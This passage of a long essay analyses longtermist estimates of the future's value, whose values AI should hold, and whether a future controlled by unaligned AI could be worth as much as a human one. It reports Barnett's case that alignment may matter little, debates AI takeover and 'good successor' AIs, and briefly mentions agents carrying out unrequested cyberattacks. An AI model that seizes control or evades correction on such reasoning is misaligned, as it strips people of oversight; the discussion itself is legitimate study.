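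On the last view, a future in which a million galaxies of happiness exactly offset a million galaxies of misery is no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn it into a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and conclude that easygoing views make up only a narrow range of the possible views. Their argument is reasonable, but their own position implies that the gamble on extinction is better than the guaranteed utopia, which is at least as hard to accept.

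The fussiest views are also hard to fit into MacAskill's model. Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive if it is certain to achieve less than 0.1% of the best feasible value. If value grows in proportion to resources, a common-sense utopia that never left the solar system would achieve far less than that and so count as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who thought such a future likely would have to put the probability of Surviving much lower than 80%.

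Someone unsure which view is right could average the values the views assign to a future, but the result depends on how the views' scales are matched. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider equal confidence in three views, two of which rate the common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one at 0.0001. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1 on all three scales, the average is about 0.53, and a future full of common-sense utopias would be mostly great.

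They reject this way of matching the scales because it makes the unlimited view's weight depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the best feasible future became vastly better on that view. Still fixing its value at 1 would have cut the view's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods they prefer give the unlimited view more influence, which lowers the estimate of Flourishing. But they call such comparisons "very thorny", and MacAskill's figure of 10% is at most as reliable as the method used to reach it.

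### Whether people would converge on good values

People can hit a narrow target if they know where it is and want to hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed for flight. If most people with power eventually understood what is good and wanted to bring it about, the future could be superb. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought this might happen even under a global dictator, because he would have a superintelligence to help him think and unlimited time to change his mind. In their view, the entrenchment scenario could therefore turn out well.

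Forethought doubts that people's values will converge. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, where they differ more. Further moral reflection could also widen their differences, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done little of that reflection so far.

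Moral progress is not much more reassuring. Values have moved in a liberal direction for a couple of centuries, but today's liberals would see any trend towards their own values as progress. Liberal societies may also have spread because they did well economically, an advantage they could lose once AI does the work. Conformity explains some of the agreement on liberal values. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after years of pressure from the American government. Many past reforms came about because the victims organised, but chickens can't organise, and designers could make digital workers who never complain.

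Superintelligent advisers would help people who wanted to know what was good. But politicians today tend to hire advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, and people who own galaxies might do the same. Great wealth might still make people more generous, because a second galaxy adds little to its owner's comfort. But Forethought notes that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also don't fade with wealth, such as a ruler's desire for as many shrines to himself as possible.

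Forethought's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality:

- If there are objective moral truths, careful thinkers might all discover them. But the truth could be so strange and demanding that people refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it in the first place.
- If morality depends on what each person would want after reflection, people will be more willing to follow it. But they start with different intuitions and would reflect in different ways, so they have little reason to end up in the same place.

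Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which minds to build and which pleasures are best. On a fussy view, that disagreement would be enough for each to regard the other's ideal future as nearly worthless. The argument against convergence therefore depends on the argument for fussiness, because rough agreement might be enough if an easygoing view is correct.

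MacAskill has revised his own estimate in response to these considerations. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to around 10%, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. With Surviving at 80%, the ratio is 396 if Flourishing is 1% and 36 if it is 10%. His estimate changed by a factor of ten through argument alone, which suggests that the evidence constrains it only loosely.

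### Trade and threats

Even if only a minority have good values, they may be able to bargain for a good future. Ord's *Moral Trade* introduced the idea that people with different moral views can make exchanges that both sides think improve the world. Forethought gives the example of Bob agreeing to recycle, which Annie cares about, if she stops littering, which bothers him.

Trade between galactic civilisations could bring enormous gains. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion galaxies to the minority. Each side would get almost everything it wanted. Superintelligence could also make contracts unbreakable, which would remove one of the usual obstacles to trade.

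Trade works best when the parties want different things, so two groups that each want every galaxy for their own favourite kind of mind have little to offer each other. Forethought's very rough guess is that people who are altruistic in the relevant way are about ten times as common among those with unlimited ambitions for the cosmos as in the whole population. If 1% of all people are altruists of this kind, about 10% of the ambitious group would be. If power were divided equally among that group and trade achieved nothing, the future would be worth about 10% of the best possible one by the altruists' standards, provided that the altruists agreed on the right values.

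Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. A ruler who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless people who do care give up some of their stars. The altruists lose resources if they give in, and if they refuse and he carries out the threat, the result may be worse than if he had never existed. Good people are probably less willing to make such threats, which puts them at a disadvantage. On the view that counts good and bad things separately, even a few threats carried out could ruin the future. Forethought says it has not studied this in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

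A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelics, which may be the best consumer goods if only pleasure matters. And if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will hold the right values, in which case nobody would trade to promote those values.

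Someone who is pessimistic about convergence and trade might conclude that they should seize power. If nobody else will ever share their values, they can get what they want only by controlling as much as possible. The autocrat in the entrenchment scenario reasons this way. Forethought replies that an ordinary person who increased their power a hundredfold, from a billionth of the world's total, would still control only a ten-millionth of it, and could probably do more good by slightly raising the chance of a future that reflective people would all endorse, if there is any such future. This reply is much less persuasive for a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, who starts with far more than a billionth.

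### Proposals for whose values to use

If nobody knows which values are right, aligning an AGI with today's best guess would be reckless. Several proposals try to keep the question open without letting whoever is most powerful decide it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree. This would avoid imposing the engineers' own values or making present prejudices permanent. But someone would still have to choose the method of extrapolation, including whether to give more weight to people's strongest intuitions or to simple principles, and whether to count animals or digital people who don't exist yet. If different methods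 lead to different answers, as Forethought expects when morality is subjective, whoever chooses the method partly chooses the values. The AI would also have to follow a very subtle instruction correctly, perhaps with no chance to fix a mistake.

In the long reflection, an idea associated with Ord, humanity would first make itself safe, then take as long as it needed to decide for itself what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible. The delay would lose little value on the total view. If the galaxies' resources would last a billion years, a thousand years of reflection would waste about a millionth of them. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 11% would gain 100,000 times as much value as that delay would lose. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a single group that launched probes in year 50 could claim the stars while everyone else was still deliberating. Anyone powerful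 enough to stop that group might also be able to end the reflection.

MacAskill prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would plausibly have very little existential risk, many thriving moral viewpoints, many futures still open and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. He regards the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. The idea is less demanding than Yudkowsky's, since no one has to specify a procedure for calculating the right values, and people could move towards it gradually. It is also much vaguer, and MacAskill leaves a fuller account for later work. Keeping futures open can conflict with keeping risk low, for instance when a dangerous minority wants to build its own superintelligence.

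These proposals affect what AI developers should do now. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values as well as being corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Forethought adds that the values developers try to give a superintelligence should make its rule as good as possible if they lose control of it, and lead it to guide society towards viatopia if they keep control. An AI with values of its own might also refuse to serve a tyrant, but it would then be less aligned in the technical sense, and there would be some risk of it disobeying a good ruler too.

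### Criticism of the model

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures worse than extinction, because it can never be negative. This is a serious omission, since people could easily create more suffering than happiness. If 95% of surviving futures were worth 10% of the best and the other 5% were as bad as the best is good, Flourishing would drop from 10% to 4.5%. If it fell below zero, improving the odds of survival would do harm. MacAskill accepts that such futures affect Flourishing, and thinks suffering deserves perhaps 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. He still suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority.

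The same critic thinks MacAskill understates his own case. The critic argues that if the future's value is a product of hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth only 10^−20 of a near-best one, which would make work on Flourishing astronomically more important than work on Surviving. The toy model doesn't support this, because adding factors also makes the best feasible future worse. With 100 independent factors, the average future is worth about 10^−30 of perfection, but a future at the 99.99th percentile is worth only about 10^−29, so Flourishing is still around 10%. The toy model also has a weakness, which is that Flourishing is about 0.1% with 30 factors, and there is no good reason why it should be lower with 30 than with 100.

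Measuring futures as fractions of the best feasible one can also mislead. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that this framing may have a "missing mood", since a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound barren when it could be far better than the present. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* goes further and criticises a model that MacAskill calibrated to moral intuitions he and his collaborators already held. It likens this to what the philosopher Karl Popper called historicism, the belief that some powerful method can work out in advance what people would otherwise have to discover for themselves. MacAskill agrees that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake, so the objection weakens his numbers more than it weakens the case for viatopia.

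Many longtermists could accept all of MacAskill's estimates and still work on alignment first. In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, an alignment researcher argues that questions about the ideal future can wait, because if developers solve technical alignment and well-intentioned people end up in command, those people can hold a long reflection and answer them then. The reply there is only that work on such questions is exploratory and its tractability unclear. A stronger reply is that technical alignment doesn't ensure that well-intentioned people end up in command, and that ensuring this is itself work on Flourishing.

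*The case for trying to make good futures better*, a Forethought employee's defence of the essays, addresses the worry that people today are like cave dwellers trying to plan the modern world, whose actions would have had no predictable effect on it. It argues that humanity may soon enter a lasting state, such as a permanent scheme for settling space, which cave dwellers could not. This shows that someone will probably have lasting influence, but not that outsiders can use that influence effectively before the decisive choices arise.

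MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position. Forethought gives several reasons for doubt. An alignment team can make progress by itself, but rights for digital people or rules for dividing up galaxies need laws and perhaps treaties. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has become much better than people at answering them, so early work may be wasted. A new field takes years to develop, so the work looks much more promising if AGI is at least three years away. People also have a selfish reason to support work on survival, but no comparable reason to support using distant galaxies well. At the $10 million per life used in American policy, avoiding a 0.1% risk of death is worth $10,000 to each American, or over $1 trillion in total.

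That lack of interest also means few people work on the problem. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel out. With the problem about 100 times larger in scale, that leaves work on Flourishing about 100 times more valuable. Yet the supplement concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". For the priorities to be equal on its figures, Flourishing would have to be between 1,000 and 10,000 times less tractable, a bigger gap than it considers likely. Forethought is optimistic mainly because of AI safety, which looked almost hopeless to its researchers in the early days and now supports dozens of organisations. Forethought suggests starting with smaller versions of the later problems, such as which values to give present AI systems and who should own the minerals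 in asteroids.

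## The value of a future run by unaligned AI

If an asteroid destroyed all complex life on Earth, nobody from Earth would settle the stars, but an unaligned AI that displaced humanity might well settle them itself, since energy and raw materials are useful for almost any goal. Longtermists usually count both events as existential catastrophes, and Greaves and MacAskill's calculation gives both futures a value of zero. Zero is roughly right for the asteroid, but the value of a future run by unaligned AI, V_U, depends on what the AI would do with the galaxies.

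If MacAskill is right about Flourishing, the comparison between V_A and V_U is closer than it looks. A near-perfect human future would be hard for an AI to match, but if people with obedient AI would achieve only a tenth of the possible value, an unaligned AI could do as well without being close to ideal.

The asteroid comparison can also make AI takeover look worse. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, aliens could still settle the galaxy, but an AI that spread everywhere and created nothing of value would shut them out. Such an AI could therefore do more harm in the long run than a nuclear war that killed everyone.

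### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who opposes pausing AI development, discusses the asteroid comparison in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He concludes that under total utilitarianism, the moral theory built on the total view, the value of technical alignment is unclear and plausibly close to zero.

Barnett begins with the theory's impartiality between species. A happy AI counts as much as an equally happy human, so it doesn't matter in itself whether the beings who fill the galaxies share human preferences. Alignment work matters only if it leads to more wellbeing, and he looks at two reasons to think it would.

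One is that unaligned AIs might not be conscious. Barnett finds this unconvincing, because aligned and unaligned AIs would probably go through similar training, and changing what an AI wants needn't change whether it feels anything. He also doubts that consciousness is rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. (A biological naturalist would reply that octopuses are alive.)

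Strange goals wouldn't rule out wellbeing either. Writers on AI risk often imagine a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett points out that a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers could get real satisfaction from their work, much as some people do from a luxury watch. He thinks such goals are unlikely anyway, because developers train AI largely on human data, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. He accepts that an AI could learn those ideas without adopting them.

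The other reason is that aligned AIs would serve people who want to create happy beings. Barnett takes this more seriously but still considers it weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Birth rates are falling, and when people do create huge numbers of conscious beings, they mostly do it for other purposes, such as farming animals for food. Most people also want to keep wild habitats natural, while an AI that cared less about nature could cover the same land with data centres full of conscious minds.

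Barnett expects people with obedient AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs that did the work were conscious would then depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper. The same would be true if the customers were unaligned AIs. He later added that alignment might even lower total wellbeing, if it made a small human population very rich when a much larger population of AIs could have lived on the same resources.

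Barnett still supports alignment work, because he thinks it is clearly good for people alive today. His conclusions depend heavily on the moral view:

| What matters most | Alignment work | Delaying AI for the sake of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing over the long run | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Survival of the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI threatens the species |
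| People alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

The one-in-three figure comes from the least cautious case in Jones's model.

### Value created on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argues in a comment that Barnett's post mostly misses the point, because the vast majority of moral value will come from people who set out to create it, and very little will be a by-product of the economy.

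He reasons that computers can produce far more wellbeing when someone uses them for that purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer running the best possible lives produces 1,000 times as much wellbeing as one running a factory. If altruists control 1% of all computing power, they produce 91% of all wellbeing. A civilisation with the same computers and no altruists would have about 9% as much wellbeing.

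If that is right, the fact that most humans aren't utilitarians is weak evidence about which future is better. Selfishness would reduce the value of both a human future and an AI future. The comparison depends on how many altruists each future would contain, how much power they would have and how good their idea of a good life would be.

Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect humans to do well by this standard. Some will reflect on their values for a very long time, with advice from minds much more intelligent than their own. He says that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, though Forethought's figures on billionaires' giving suggest otherwise. Altruists might also be able to buy computing power cheaply. If 90% of people mainly wanted status, they might compete for land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and the other 10%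 could end up with most of the computers.

Barnett replied that an AI that gives itself intense pleasure adds as much wellbeing as one that gives the same pleasure to someone else. That is true under total utilitarianism, but selfish beings have no particular reason to create many others. Ten billion selfish people, however happy, would be negligible next to the population altruists could create. Greenblatt also suspects that AIs trained by current methods would want particular outcomes in the world and have no preferences about their own experiences.

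Many people in AI safety would go further and expect no wellbeing at all. Another commenter traced this to Yudkowsky's view of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. On this view, joy, curiosity and friendship are goals that humans have rather than parts of intelligence, so an AI could be extremely capable without having or wanting any of them.

Another reply to Barnett uses a toy model. Suppose that a million moral outlooks are compatible with human moral concepts, and that humans hold 1,000 of them in equal measure, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity would give utilitarianism a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI would hold a random selection of the million, so on average it would give utilitarianism a weight of 1 in a million, however many outlooks it held. The aligned AI would therefore be 1,000 times better by utilitarian standards.

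Barnett rejects the assumption that AIs would acquire their outlooks at random. He argues that creating good experiences is a fairly simple idea, so many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at it, and that humanity's modest interest in it is probably not unusual. The commenter replies that some humans are utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that if AIs lack these, fewer of them will care about wellbeing. Neither side has much evidence about how minds unlike ours come to care about others.

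Greenblatt guesses that humans in general would achieve roughly 5% to 20% of what he would consider best after reflection, and that unaligned AI would achieve roughly 1% to 5%. These ranges correspond to V_A and V_U. He says his work in the field may bias him, and he considers the published arguments for preferring human control fairly weak.

### The charge of speciesism

In a later post, Barnett criticises what he calls the standard case for delaying AI, which combines Bostrom's argument for ranking safety above speed with the claim that delay would make AI safer. Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument is about losing all future value, whereas an AI takeover might only change who creates that value. He infers that people who treat a takeover as a total loss usually assume that the human species matters for its own sake. He calls this assumption speciesist because it favours some beings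 over others by species alone.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett compares AI takeover to each generation being replaced by the next. Everyone alive today will eventually die and leave the world to people with different values, yet nobody calls this an existential catastrophe. He says he would be happy to grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would with human children who don't share his exact values.

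Critics replied that people share genes and a culture with their descendants, so their descendants' values are likely to be much closer to their own than an AI's would be. Barnett answered that human data will shape the AIs people actually build. He also noted that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so anyone who values it can't rely on human descent to preserve it. This is a fair reason to doubt that human values will last, but it doesn't show that AI would preserve them any better.

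Greenblatt denies that partiality to humans explains most of the disagreement. He predicts that the same people would be considerably more willing to see aliens in charge. He thinks they are pessimistic, perhaps mistakenly, about how AIs would behave. Trusting aliens but not AIs isn't speciesist, because it rests on a prediction about AI.

Barnett also accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AIs would lack feelings or care less than humans about wellbeing, but he complains that few people have made this argument carefully. A critic responded that the burden of proof is on Barnett, because it is a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse, so people should suspend judgement. But someone who has to decide whether to fund alignment work can't suspend judgement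 about V_U, because either choice implies some estimate of it.

Other critics saw no reason to be impartial in Barnett's sense. They argued that people can only judge the future by their own values, and that an AI that doesn't share those values will probably create a future people consider worse. One critic compared preferring one's own values to Barnett's view that conscious beings matter and rocks don't. Barnett replied that "our values" might mean those of one person, the present generation or the whole species, and that these often conflict. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how arbitrary the argument sounds.

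The critics are right that nobody has to be a total utilitarian, and Barnett, who doesn't believe in objective moral truths, agrees. But the critics' reply creates a problem for longtermists. An estimate of 10^24 future lives matters so much because the total view counts every happy life, whoever lives it. Someone who discounts happy AIs needs a different view, on which vast numbers matter but only for some kinds of life. A person could coherently want galaxies full of love and knowledge and care very little about galaxies full of contented paperclip makers, but this is not the total view that Greaves and MacAskill use in their main calculation.

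To show that most people don't put the species first, Barnett imagines a choice. Everyone alive could have 100 more years in utopia and then die painlessly, leaving the world to conscious aliens. Or they could have two hellish years and a painful death, after which new humans would replace them. Most people would presumably choose the utopia. But they could still think human extinction is terrible, because saving the species in this example means misery for everyone alive.

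### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano takes a middle position. He thinks some unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity but many would not, so people need to work out which are which. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth zero, a future run by a good successor must be worth at least 90% of V_A.

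Christiano observes that many people feel humanity should be happy for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks this feeling comes from comparing AI to children, when it would be just as accurate to compare it to corporations. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes a passage in which he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit. Barnett replies that even this AI could be conscious and take satisfaction in its profits.

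Christiano thinks that reply confuses whether an AI deserves kindness with whether its goals would lead to a good future. An AI could deserve kindness and still have goals that would lead to a bad future. He thinks an AI's preferences matter far more to the long-run future than its experiences do. He and Greenblatt both doubt that conscious beings would flourish in large numbers as a side effect of some other goal.

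He also warns that companies may soon be able to make AI that is better than humans at seeming human. People who doubted that such an AI should run the world might then look like moral monsters. He recognises the opposite danger too, since people have often terribly mistreated beings that deserved their sympathy.

To show that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, Christiano describes a deliberately far-fetched plan:

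1. Developers simulate a planet like Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
2. They test whether its members are "nice", which here means willing to hand their own world to a similar civilisation rather than run a 10% risk of extinction.
3. If the members pass, the developers show them the real world and give them control of it.

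These beings would be unaligned, because nobody would have designed them to want what humans want. But their values would have developed in much the same way as ours, and Christiano sees no strong reason to expect them to make worse use of the galaxies. If every nice civilisation followed the plan, they would in effect exchange worlds, and none of them would have to risk extinction. The test is supposed to stop cruel civilisations from taking advantage of the plan.

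He admits the plan is implausible and hopelessly impractical. A commenter added that predicting how simulated aliens would behave might be about as hard as alignment. The example still shows that an AI's values could be good even though nobody intended them, as long as the right kind of process produced them. It gives much less reason for optimism about an AI trained to complete commercial tasks.

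Christiano guessed that unaligned AI, flourishing on its own terms, would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to align it. He said more thought could move this figure to 0% or to more than 90%. He would strongly prefer alignment even if the AI was probably a good successor, because people who kept control could keep thinking and hand it over later.

This option can be valuable even if AI would do as well as humans on average. Suppose V_A is 0.10 of the value of the best feasible future, and V_U is equally likely to be 0 or 0.20. The average V_U is also 0.10, so alignment would gain nothing without the option. If people who stayed in control would learn the true V_U, and hand over to AI whenever it would do better, the aligned future would be worth (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.20), or 0.15. Lowering the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would then gain 0.01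 × (0.15 − 0.10), or 0.0005.

The gain depends on people being willing to give up power. If there were only a 10% chance that they would hand over power when they should, the gain would fall to 0.00005. Barnett objects that the argument for keeping options open arbitrarily prioritizes the values of the human species. Greenblatt accepts that keeping humans in control preserves options only to the extent that they would choose reasonably.

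Forethought considers handing control to AIs that pursue what is good. If developers built them to do this, these AIs would be aligned, even if the results seemed alien to people today. Forethought argues that, to justify the handover, they would only have to do better than the default future, which it expects to be far from ideal. It also suggests a compromise in which present human values govern the space around Earth, while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

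### What a one-point fall in risk is worth

All these positions can go into the formula for the gain from alignment work, Δp × (V_A − V_U). Suppose the work lowers the chance of an unaligned takeover by one percentage point, so Δp is 0.01, and take V_A to be 0.10, MacAskill's round figure for Flourishing.

| How unaligned AI does | V_U | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates nothing of value | 0 | 0.01 × (0.10 − 0) | 0.001 |
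| Half as well as humans | 0.05 | 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.05) | 0.0005 |
| Somewhat better than humans | 0.12 | 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.12) | −0.0002 |

The gains are fractions of the value of the best feasible future. Christiano's guess of 25% would put V_U at 0.025 and the gain at 0.00075. If unaligned AI produced a future with more suffering than happiness, V_U would be negative and the gain would exceed 0.001.

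Halving the gain makes little difference to the comparison with malaria nets. If unaligned AI would do 99% as well as humans, Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate for a $100 donation would fall from 100 lives to one, which is still 40 times their estimate for bednets. V_U would have to be almost exactly equal to V_A, or higher, to remove the longtermist case for alignment.

If a future with unaligned AI would be more valuable than one with aligned AI, successful alignment work makes the future worse. Barnett accepts that a strict total utilitarian might then prefer to create unaligned AI, even if it drove humans extinct. He doesn't recommend this, partly because he also cares about people alive today.

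The gain disappears only if the average V_U equals V_A, so being very unsure about V_U is not enough to make it zero. Someone who thought 0, 0.05 and 0.12 equally likely would have an average V_U of about 0.057, and a one-percentage-point fall in risk would still produce a gain of about 0.0004. Barnett gives reasons to think V_U is above zero and some ways in which it might exceed V_A, but does not show that the average equals V_A.

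His arguments are also in tension with each other. AIs that learned human values from human data would tend to bring V_U closer to V_A, which makes alignment less important. But the more closely they resembled humans, the less reason there would be to expect them to do better than humans. Anyone who puts V_U above V_A has to think that AIs would learn people's concern for wellbeing without their selfishness or their attachment to untouched nature, even though the same data contains all three.

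MacAskill's arguments about Flourishing don't settle the comparison either. If good futures are a very narrow target, humans will probably miss it, which lowers V_A, but an AI with accidental goals will probably miss it by more. If many different futures are nearly as good as the best, V_U and V_A could both be high.

### What evidence from current AI can show

Researchers can't observe an AI civilisation, but they can ask current AI models what they value, offer them choices and watch what they do when their instructions conflict. The models of 2025 and 2026 could fluently discuss wellbeing, fairness and cruelty, which fits Barnett's prediction that AIs would acquire human moral concepts.

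However, fluency is poor evidence that a model cares about these things. Con artists also understand what other people value. Developers train chatbots to sound considerate, so we would expect kind answers equally from a model that cared about people and a model that had only learned which answers earn approval. Christiano's warning about sympathy applies here, because an AI's manner becomes weaker evidence of what it cares about as developers get better at making AI seem humane.

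The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited are harder to dismiss as an act because nobody requested them. They are evidence that AI systems can do serious harm that their makers never wanted. That evidence bears mainly on p, the probability that unaligned AI ends up in control. It is much weaker evidence about V_U, because an agent that breaks into a computer during a task may have no settled preferences about what to do with a galaxy.

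Tests of ordinary models may also lead us to overestimate V_U, which concerns only AIs that end up in control against their makers' intentions. One of Greenblatt's key questions is what preferences training would give AIs that succeed in seizing power. An AI willing to take power from people by force has put its own goals above theirs, so it may be less benevolent than a typical chatbot. But Greenblatt also counts it as a takeover if AIs gain legal rights and property and then become extremely wealthy. AIs that gained power this way need not be as ruthless.

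The AIs that eventually take control may differ from today's in their training and abilities, and may have had much longer to reflect on their goals. Human values also change, and Greenblatt expects them to change far more over the next 10 million years than they did over the last 2,000. An experiment on a 2026 model cannot show what AIs or humans would eventually value. Behaviour alone also cannot show whether a model feels anything, which on many moral views matters as much as its goals.

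Some experiments could still narrow the range. Researchers could check whether a model's concern for others survives further training that rewards only results, and whether the model still acts on that concern when doing so sets back its other goals and it has no sign that anyone is watching. They could also test whether the concern extends to beings that developers never trained the model to protect, such as wild animals or other AIs. If models from different developers consistently passed these tests, that would be a reason to raise estimates of V_U. If their concern disappeared whenever it got in the way of a task, the automated PepsiCo would look like the better comparison.

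## Futures dominated by suffering

Most of the calculations so far have given extinction a value of zero and assumed that a large future run by people would be worth more. But a civilisation with enough computers to run 10^38 happy minds at once could run as many miserable ones instead. Longtermists use the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Even a future that the total view rates very highly can contain suffering on that scale. If 10^24 people live in the future, 99% of them happily and 1% in severe distress, then 10^22 people suffer, about 100 billion times the number who have lived so far.

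### Where the suffering would come from

Suffering can spread without anyone wanting it. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral views that put reducing suffering first, gives factory farming as an example of suffering caused by indifference. Digital workers might fare no better than farmed animals. Suppose a company's digital workers are conscious, the company doubts this, and keeping them comfortable would cut their output by 1%. Customers would never see the distress, a kinder competitor would have to charge more, and the company could copy one badly designed worker a trillion times.

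An unaligned AI might cause suffering in pursuit of some unrelated goal. Gloor suggests it could build conscious overseers and scientists to run its projects, or simulate the history of evolution in enough detail to include the animals' pain. People disagree about whether programs can feel anything, but he argues that even a 5% chance that they can matters a great deal, because so many minds are at stake.

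Conflict between powerful agents is another possible source of suffering, because someone who makes a threat may have to carry it out. Forethought points out that some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. If a given amount of computing power could produce 100 times as much suffering as happiness, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources would cancel out the happiness produced with the other 99%. Forethought is also unsure that rival groups would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last.

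Gloor thinks the best futures are much more likely than the worst, because people will aim for good outcomes, while a very bad one requires things to go wrong in specific ways. But there are many such ways. If ten of them were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%.

### How much suffering should count

The value of a mixed future depends on how suffering weighs against happiness. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity survives and settles space, with three possible results:

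| Future | Probability | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| Mixed | 40% | 30 | 10 |
| Terrible | 10% | 0 | 50 |

Expected happiness is 62 and expected suffering is 9.5. If a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, the expected value is

62 − 9.5 × w

This comes to 52.5 if w is 1, 24 if w is 4 and −33 if w is 10. If the weight w is above about 6.5, survival is worse in expectation than extinction. The result is sensitive to the chance of the terrible future. If the terrible future had a 1% chance and the good future a 59% chance, the break-even weight would be about 14.

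MacAskill bases his own weight of 4 to 10 on draft work that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right. He still favours work on making good futures better, partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and notes that many people who worked on them concluded that they were "clueless" about what would help.

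His first reason requires suffering to be rarer than in the table. In the table, the expected shortfall from a future with 100 units of happiness is 38 units. The expected suffering is as bad as that shortfall at a weight of 4, and two and a half times as bad at a weight of 10. His second reason doesn't depend on the weight, but he has the same worry about work on Flourishing.

Some philosophers doubt that any finite weight on suffering is right. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme, unrelenting suffering of trillions of beings. Adding more happy people to the future won't persuade someone who answers no. The strictest version of this view holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, which implies that a single headache would make an otherwise perfect world worse than an empty one.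 Milder versions apply only above some threshold of suffering, and their proponents have to justify where they set it.

Better measurement wouldn't settle the dispute. Summarizing Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering*, Southan explains that even someone who knew exactly how much happiness and suffering a future would contain would still have to decide how to weigh them morally. Gloor adds that the two have no natural common unit, and that nobody has experienced the extremes that advanced technology might make possible.

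### Priorities for downside-focused views

Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given the facts about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. These include views on which only suffering matters and many on which adding happy people to the world is not especially important. He guesses that a view becomes downside-focused when it gives extreme suffering about 100 times as much weight as the best possible happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times. He sets the threshold this high because he expects the future to look very good to anyone who weighs the two equally. If he and MacAskill are measuring the same thing, the weight MacAskill gives suffering is well below that threshold.

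One critic objected that the category combines people who would prefer humanity not to exist with people who want it to settle space. Gloor replied that moral views fall roughly into two groups based on what they recommend for the long-term future, even when their reasons differ.

To show what downside-focused views recommend, he compares two futures, each with a 10% chance. In one, life on Earth goes on forever as it is now. In the other, settlers fill space with suffering. Suppose the first contains one unit of suffering and the second a billion. Turning the first into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation, while lowering the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent 10 million.

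Reducing the risk of extinction from pandemics or nuclear war looks much less attractive on these views, because an extinct humanity could not spread suffering through space. Gloor estimates that 80% to 90% of large catastrophes of this kind would only delay settlement, so preventing all of them would make settlement 10% to 20% more likely. Prevention also has a benefit, because survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild with worse values or more hostile politics. He tentatively thinks the harm from making settlement more likely outweighs this benefit. In the example above, with a weight of 10, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point changes the expected value by 0.01 × −33, or −0.33, while moving one percentage point from the terrible future to the good one adds 5.9.

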